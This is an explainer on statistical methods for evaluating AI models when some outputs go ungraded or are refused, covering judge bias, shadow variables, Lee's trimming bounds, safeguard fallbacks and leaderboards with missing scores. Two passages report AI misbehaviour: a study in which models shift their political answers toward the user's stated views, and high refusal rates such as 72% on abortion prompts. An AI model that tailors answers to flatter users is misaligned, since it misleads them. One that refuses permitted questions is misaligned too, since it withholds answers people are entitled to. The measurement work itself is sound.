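Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are bad. The judge flags 60 of the bad ones and 40 good ones. People check all 100 flagged outputs and a random 10% of the 900 others, where they find four more bad ones. Among the checked outputs, the judge flagged 60 of 64 bad ones, or 94%, but its true rate is 60%. Each checked unflagged output stands for ten, so the four bad ones represent 40, which gives the correct rate of 60 out of 100. This correction assumes that checking depended only on the judge's verdict. If people chose to check unflagged outputs that looked wrong, the four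 would stand for fewer than 40.

Selection of that kind can reverse a relationship. Suppose 10% of polished answers are wrong, and people check a polished answer only when something else raises doubt, which happens for 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 polished answers, they check 60 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so 57% of the checked answers are wrong. If they check every clumsy answer and 30% of those are wrong, polished answers look worse than clumsy ones in the graded data, although they are wrong only a third as often. A judge trained on these grades would learn to penalize polished writing.

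*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* found signs of this in hospital data. Doctors may send a patient with a normal-looking electrocardiogram for an invasive heart test because of symptoms or blood results that the models weren't given. Among tested patients, three models that read electrocardiograms scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a measure of ranking where 0.5 is chance. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, so they tended to rank higher-risk patients as safer. The two sets of scores aren't strictly comparable, because the outcome was a procedure to restore blood flow for tested patients and a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested ones. But this difference alone would not obviously push a useful model's score below chance.

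### Shadow variables

Unlike an instrument, which affects whether an output gets graded but not its quality, a shadow variable is related to quality. Among outputs with the same true grade and recorded features, it is unrelated to which ones were graded. An LLM judge's verdict can qualify as a shadow variable if the judge evaluates graded and ungraded answers the same way and the human graders never see the verdict.

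In the running example, suppose the judge's verdicts on the science answers split like this.

| Science answers | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, correct | 69 | 6 |
| Graded, wrong | 21 | 54 |
| Ungraded | 66 | 84 |

Let each graded correct answer stand for *a* ungraded correct ones, and each graded wrong answer for *b* ungraded wrong ones. If the verdict is a shadow variable, *a* and *b* are the same in both columns, so

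69*a* + 21*b* = 66

6*a* + 54*b* = 84

The solution is *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5. This means 25% of the ungraded science answers, about 37 or 38, are correct, and the overall score is about 67.3%. It also implies that graders marked 67% of the correct science answers but only 40% of the wrong ones.

With only two possible grades and two verdicts, this is the Rogan-Gladen calculation in another form, and it is just as unstable when the judge is poor. If the evaluator instead used the same verdicts as an ordinary feature for weighting, they would estimate that 39% of the ungraded science answers are correct, and the estimated score would be 69.4%.

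The main assumption fails if graders skip long answers and the judge passes long answers too readily. The judge would then wrongly pass too many of the ungraded answers. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong recommend recording features that affect responses, such as customer type in their setting, and holding them fixed. Here the evaluator could do this by solving the equations separately for short and long answers. If the judge's verdict determines which outputs go to a person, the verdict can't be a shadow variable. But if nothing else affects the choice, grades are missing at random given the verdict, and weighting is the right method.

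With more possible grades, a single verdict may not give an exact answer. A satisfaction rating from 1 to 5 has five unknown numbers like *a* and *b*, but a yes-or-no verdict gives only two equations, so many solutions fit. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong call such a measurement a weak shadow variable and use linear programming to find the lowest and highest averages among the solutions. This range is never wider than the worst-case bounds, even if the judge is biased.

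They also provide a way to relax the assumption. In the running example, if *a* and *b* may differ between passed and failed answers by up to a factor of 1.25 from their averages, the overall score is between 65.8% and 68.3%. The factor would have to be about 2 for the score to reach the 70% pass mark, so the conclusion that the system fails still holds under a moderate violation of the assumption. These figures leave out sampling error.

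### A test on customer-service ratings

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tried the method on 3,300 Chinese customer-service dialogues from the retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. To simulate missing ratings, the researchers prompted language models to play customers with different personalities and give their likelihood of leaving a rating. They also prompted models to assess the service and used those assessments as the weak shadow variables.

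The average range was 0.23 points wide, compared with 2.05 for the worst-case bounds, and its middle was off by 0.06 points on average. The assessments did not have to be very accurate to achieve this, as their rank correlations with the annotators' ratings averaged only 0.29 to 0.39.

Yes-or-no prompts about whether the problem was solved did best, with an average width of 0.162. Prompts that took the view of a neutral service auditor gave 0.222, and prompts that imitated the particular customer gave 0.255. Imitating the customer can help predict the rating, but may also pick up traits that affect whether the customer leaves one. An evaluator who wants a shadow variable should therefore ask the judge a narrow factual question about the answer.

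The experiment can't show that real people's decisions to leave ratings satisfy the assumption, because language models simulated the responses. Two of the three models used for this also produced assessments. The researchers checked the assumption by comparing response probabilities among dialogues with the same true rating, and the gaps were below 0.045 for every prompt. That check required all the ratings, so it is impossible in a real evaluation, where some grades are missing. If the assumption is badly wrong, a range that is 89% narrower is more likely to miss the truth.

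The data were also easier than many evaluations in one respect, because 91% of the ratings were 3 or 4. The middle of the range had about 41% less error than older methods. This is weak evidence about how well those methods can perform, because the Heckman model in the test had no separate instrument and the pattern-mixture model assumed a penalty of zero.

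## Comparing models that leave different outputs ungraded

Readers of a leaderboard often care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores. If the same hard prompts go ungraded for both models, both scores may be too high by about the same amount, and the difference between them can still be roughly right. But the ungraded prompts are rarely the same, because the models' developers set their filters differently and the models' answers fail in different ways.

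Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy prompts and 100 hard ones. Model X declines 10 of the hard prompts, and Model Y declines 80 of them.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts correct | 90 of 100 answered | 85 of 100 answered |
| Hard prompts correct | 54 of 90 answered | 10 of 20 answered |
| Complete-case mean | 75.8% | 79.2% |
| Refusals counted as failures | 72.0% | 47.5% |
| Weighted by difficulty | 75.0% | 67.5% |

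Model X is more accurate on both kinds of prompt, but Model Y has the higher complete-case mean because five sixths of its answers are to easy prompts, compared with just over half of X's. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures has no missing data and can use the result in the fourth row. The comparison is harder if the score should describe how the models would have done had they answered the prompts they refused.

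### Bounds on a difference

The worst-case bounds for a single model put X between 72.0% and 77.0%, and Y between 47.5% and 87.5%. X's lead is smallest if X would have got all its declined prompts wrong and Y would have got all of its own right. The opposite case gives the largest lead. With *L* and *H* for each model's lower and upper bound,

Smallest lead = *L*<sub>X</sub> − *H*<sub>Y</sub> = 72.0 − 87.5 = −15.5 points

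Largest lead = *H*<sub>X</sub> − *L*<sub>Y</sub> = 77.0 − 47.5 = +29.5 points

The range is 45 points wide, the sum of the two ungraded shares, 5% and 40%. Prompts that both models declined count in both shares, because one model might have answered correctly and the other not.

If the two models' bounds overlap, either model could be ahead. If they don't, the order of the models on these prompts is certain. Ordinary confidence intervals, by contrast, can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant.

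X is probably the better model here, but this conclusion depends on a judgment about the declined prompts. To tie X, Y would need to get 49 to 59 of its 80 declined prompts right (61% to 74%), depending on how X would do on the 10 it declined. Y was right on only half of the hard prompts it tried.

### Prompts that both models answered

A common alternative is a matched comparison, which scores both models only on the prompts that both answered. Suppose Y declined all 10 prompts that X declined, so the 200 prompts fall into these groups.

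| Group | Prompts | X correct | Y correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer | 120 | 105 (87.5%) | 95 (79.2%) |
| Only X answers | 70 | 39 (55.7%) | Unknown |
| Only Y answers | 0 | None | None |
| Neither answers | 10 | Unknown | Unknown |

On the 120 shared prompts, X leads by 8.3 points. Matching ranks the models correctly because both now answer the same questions.

Statisticians call this sorting principal stratification, after a 2002 paper by Frangakis and Rubin. It groups people by what they would do under each treatment, and the FDA's principal stratum strategy uses the same idea. In a drug trial, nobody can see which group a patient belongs to, because each patient usually gets only one treatment. An evaluator can run both models on every prompt and use the log to sort the prompts into groups. But if a model refuses a prompt on some runs and answers it on others, a single run will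 put some prompts in the wrong group.

The 8.3 points are an estimate of X's lead on the 120 prompts that both models answer, 100 of which are easy. We can infer little from it about the other 80 prompts, which are all hard. X answered 70 of those alone and got 56% right, and Y could have got any number of the 70 right if it had answered. A hospital that wants a model for difficult cases would learn almost nothing from the matched score.

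The set of prompts that both models answered also changes from pair to pair. X can beat Y on one set, Y can beat Z on another, and Z can beat X on a third. Using only prompts that every model answered prevents this, but that set shrinks quickly as models are added. If ten models each independently decline a random 10% of prompts, only about 35% remain.

### Lee's trimming bounds

A company that compares two models on live traffic usually sends each request to only one of them, so it can't see which requests the other model would have answered. The economist David Lee studied a similar problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), which looked at Job Corps, a US job training program. Applicants got places at random, but researchers could observe wages only for people who had a job. If the program helped some people find work, the employed people who got a place were no longer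 comparable to the employed people who didn't.

Besides random assignment, Lee's solution needs one assumption, called monotonicity, which is that the treatment can cause some outcomes to be observed or cause some to go unobserved, but not both. In his study, this meant that training might help people into work but never keep them out of it. For two models, it means that the more permissive model would answer every request that the more cautious one answers.

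Suppose a company splits 2,000 requests at random.

| | Permissive model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Requests received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answered | 900 | 800 |
| Correct | 720 (80%) | 560 (70%) |

Because the split was random, the cautious model would also have answered about 800 of the permissive model's 1,000 requests. Under monotonicity, the permissive model answered all of these. It answered 900 in total, so a fair comparison must exclude the other 100 or so, which only the permissive model would answer.

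Nobody knows which 100 they are, so Lee's method removes the 100 best results to get one bound and the 100 worst to get the other. If all 100 were correct, the permissive model's accuracy on the shared requests is (720 − 100)/800, or 77.5%. If all 100 were wrong, it is 720/800, or 90.0%. The cautious model scored 70.0% on the same kind of request, so the permissive model leads by 7.5 to 20 points. With continuous scores, the evaluator would remove the highest 11.1% of the permissive model's scores for one bound and the lowest 11.1% for the other.

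Worst-case bounds over all the requests would run from −4 to +26 points, so they would not show which model ranks higher. Lee's bounds do show this, even allowing for a standard error of about 2.2 points at the lower end. But like a matched comparison, they apply only to requests that both models would answer.

Monotonicity is often doubtful for models from different developers. In the extreme case, the cautious model would have answered every request that the permissive one declined. Both models would then have answered only 700 of the 1,000 requests, and the range would widen to between −6 and +34 points. Refusals can differ this much even between models from the same developer. LatchBio found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused more often than Claude Opus 5 in one harness and less often in the other.

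The assumption is easier to defend when the comparison is between a strict and a loose setting of the same filter on one model. The company can also test it by running both models on a few hundred of the same requests and counting those that only the cautious model answers. Lee showed that recorded features can also narrow the bounds. The company would use them to group similar cases, trim within each group, and then combine the results.

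### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on long professional tasks taken from experts' past projects. An agent passes a task only if it earns full credit. On the 152 public tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 passed 22.0%, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%.

Fable 5's safeguards diverted about 35% of the tasks to Opus 4.8, so the pass rates on the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives separately, serve as a form of matched comparison.

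| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched by the fallback | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | Not given | Not given |
| All | 22.0% | 24.0% | 15.8% |

GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.0 on the untouched tasks. But Fable 5's figures imply 21.0% overall, not 22.0%. Sun and colleagues' published results confirm the 22.0%, so one or more of the other three figures is probably wrong. The table shows how much each would have to change if the other two were right.

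| Figure | Reported | Needed for 22.0% overall |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks diverted | About 35% | 15% |
| Pass rate on untouched tasks | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Pass rate on diverted tasks | 17.6% | 20.5% |

If the second row contains the error, Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by one point on the untouched tasks. With roughly 99 tasks, one point is a single task, so the two models are best treated as tied.

The comparison with Opus 4.8 has a different weakness. Opus 4.8's reported pass rate on the untouched tasks, 15.8%, is identical to its pass rate on all 152 tasks. This may be a coincidence, or the article may have compared Opus 4.8's score on all tasks with Fable 5's score on the untouched ones. If so, Fable 5's seven-point lead doesn't compare the two models on the same tasks.

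Neither comparison shows how Fable 5 would have done on the diverted tasks by itself. Its unaided score would be about 15% if it had failed them all and about 50% if it had passed them all, so it could be anywhere from 9 points behind GPT-5.5 to 26 points ahead. The safeguards mostly flagged science tasks, so scores on the remaining tasks are also little help to a scientist choosing between the models.

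Timeouts cause a smaller loss that also varies by harness. Sun and colleagues stopped every run after five hours, which cut off about 1% of runs in the lightest harnesses and 5.7% in one called OpenClaw. With GPT-5.5, OpenClaw passed 21.1% of tasks and a simplified version of it, ALE-Claw, passed 23.0%. Timeouts alone could explain that 1.9-point gap if they were as common in OpenClaw's GPT-5.5 runs as in its other runs. The cause of the gap matters for judging which harness leads to better decisions, but not for choosing one to finish work within five hours.

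The June standings are also out of date. The top pass rate on the leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is 45.9%, but this version uses 122 public tasks instead of 152, so its scores are not directly comparable with the June scores.

### Liberal and conservative users

A comparison can also be between one model's answers under two conditions. *Framing the Narrative* gave models political survey questions along with an invented biography of the user, then measured how much more liberal the answers were, on a five-point scale, when the user was liberal rather than conservative. Claude Haiku 5.5 at first refused 25.5% of the prompts with a conservative user and 16.2% of those with a liberal one, so the two averages covered different sets of questions.

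As a check, the study recalculated each gap using only the question and user-profile combinations that the model had answered for both a liberal and a conservative user. It also gave worst-case ranges. The table shows four of the models after retries, including Llama 3.1 8B, which was not part of the main analysis.

| Model | Gap, all usable answers | Gap, matched | Combinations kept | Worst-case range |
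|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.679 | 0.679 | 99.8% | 0.676 to 0.682 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.121 | 1.084 | 85.6% | 0.769 to 1.427 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.615 | 0.579 | 78.9% | −0.045 to 1.146 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.468 | 0.460 | 74.9% | −0.199 to 1.108 |

Matching barely changed the gaps, so they did not come from comparing different questions. But the matched gap of 0.579 for Claude Haiku 5.5 leaves out a fifth of the combinations, and the model's first-pass refusals were concentrated on abortion, where it refused 72% of prompts. The gap therefore probably reflects few of the answers it would have given on abortion.

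The worst-case range for Claude Haiku 5.5 includes zero, so the data alone can't prove that the model leans toward the user's politics. As some reassurance, the study counts each missing answer as neutral, which gives a gap of 0.551. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because counting missing answers as neutral, the midpoint of the scale, must give the midpoint of the worst-case range, whatever those answers would have been.

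A tipping point is more informative because it shows how extreme the missing answers would have to be for the gap to vanish. They would have to be about 92% of the way from neutral to the worst case. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the liberal end, answers to liberal users would have to average about 1.15 and answers to conservative users about 4.85. The missing answers would therefore have to contradict users almost as strongly as the scale allows, and this would have to happen only on the prompts the model declined.

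The model answered some prompts only after a retry. The gap on these prompts was 0.472, smaller than the other gaps but clearly positive. If the prompts the model never answered resemble these, the true gap over all prompts is a little below 0.6.

The matched gaps of 0.579 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.679 for GPT-6 Luna suggest that Claude Haiku 5.5 adapts to users less, but none of this evidence establishes it. GPT-6 Luna's whole range lies inside Claude Haiku 5.5's. The matching was also done within each model, so the two gaps are still based on different questions. A fair comparison would use only the combinations that both models answered for both kinds of user.

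For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matching reduced the gap from 1.06 to 0.90. Only 59% of its prompts had a usable rating even after retries, and ratings were missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). The study excluded the model from the biography analysis, which was sensible but limits the finding to models that usually give a rating.

### One model at two dates

Changing a model's safeguards can change its score even if the underlying model stays the same. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had retrained Fable 5's biology classifier after rewriting the rules for which requests to block. In Anthropic's own testing across its products, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. By then, the fallback model for these requests had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

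Suppose a benchmark has 100 biology questions. The model gets 75% of any group of them right, its fallback gets 60%, and an update cuts the number of blocked questions from 80 to 12.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked questions | 80 | 12 |
| Score with the fallback's answers | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Score with refusals as failures | 15.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy on questions unblocked both times | 75.0% | 75.0% |

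The blended score rises by 10.2 points, which is the share of questions newly unblocked (68%) times the gap between the two models (15 points). A plot of this score over time would suggest that the model had improved when it had not. The last row is a matched comparison across dates, and it correctly shows no change. That comparison would use only 20 questions here, assuming the update blocked no questions that were previously allowed.

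Results on a real benchmark might change much less. The August update mainly helped with everyday health and educational questions, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the fallback. So the update might remove far fewer than 85% of the fallbacks on a test of professional biology.

Scores can also fall. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June on APEX-SWE, the company's software engineering benchmark. Anthropic later withdrew the model and re-released it with an added safety classifier, and Mercor then measured 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from production-style data, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, a test of office work, the model solved 243 of 480 tasks, down from 246.

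Mercor attributes the lost points to the added safeguards, and the uneven pattern fits that explanation. Comparing the number of blocked tasks at both dates would test it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has improved should keep the stop reasons from the earlier run and repeat the prompts that were not blocked in that run. If a competing model's score dates from before a safeguard change, the evaluator should rerun that model too.

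### Leaderboards with empty cells

A model may have no score on one of a leaderboard's benchmarks because the model is too expensive to run or its developer keeps it private. If the leaderboard averages only the available scores, missing the hardest benchmark raises the model's average.

Evaluators can handle missing scores by using ranks instead, which also avoids averaging percentages with quantities such as minutes or dollars. For each benchmark, the evaluator takes the known order of the models and considers every complete order compatible with it. A model's Borda count is the number of other models it beats, averaged over those complete orders and then summed across benchmarks. If individual outputs have scores, the same calculation works with prompts in place of benchmarks.

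Suppose four models have these ranks on three benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1st | 1st | 4th | 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 |
| L | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 |
| M | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| N | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

L wins. Now suppose K's developer doesn't submit a result for Benchmark 3. The known order there is L, M, N, and K could fit into any of four places. K's average over those places is (3 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4, or 1.5 points. L beats M and N in every order and K in three of the four, so it averages 2.75 points.

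K's total is now 7.5 and L's is 6.75, so K has moved into first place because its developer hid its worst result. This method gives a model with a missing score the middle rank on average, because the known order of the other models provides no evidence for a better or worse place. Any developer that expects a below-average rank gains by leaving the cell empty. The method works as intended when cells are empty for reasons unrelated to performance, which is the missing-completely-at-random assumption applied to whole benchmarks.

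Counting an empty cell as last place removes the incentive, but it also penalizes a model that the leaderboard's owner couldn't afford to run. The owner can avoid this by recording why each cell is empty and giving last place only when a developer chose not to submit. Requiring developers to name their benchmarks before they see any results would also help.

Bounds also work for ranks. K would have 6 points to L's 7 if it had come last on Benchmark 3, and 9 points to L's 6 if it had come first. Without K's result, the leaderboard doesn't show which model is better, so it should list them as tied for first until someone runs the missing test.
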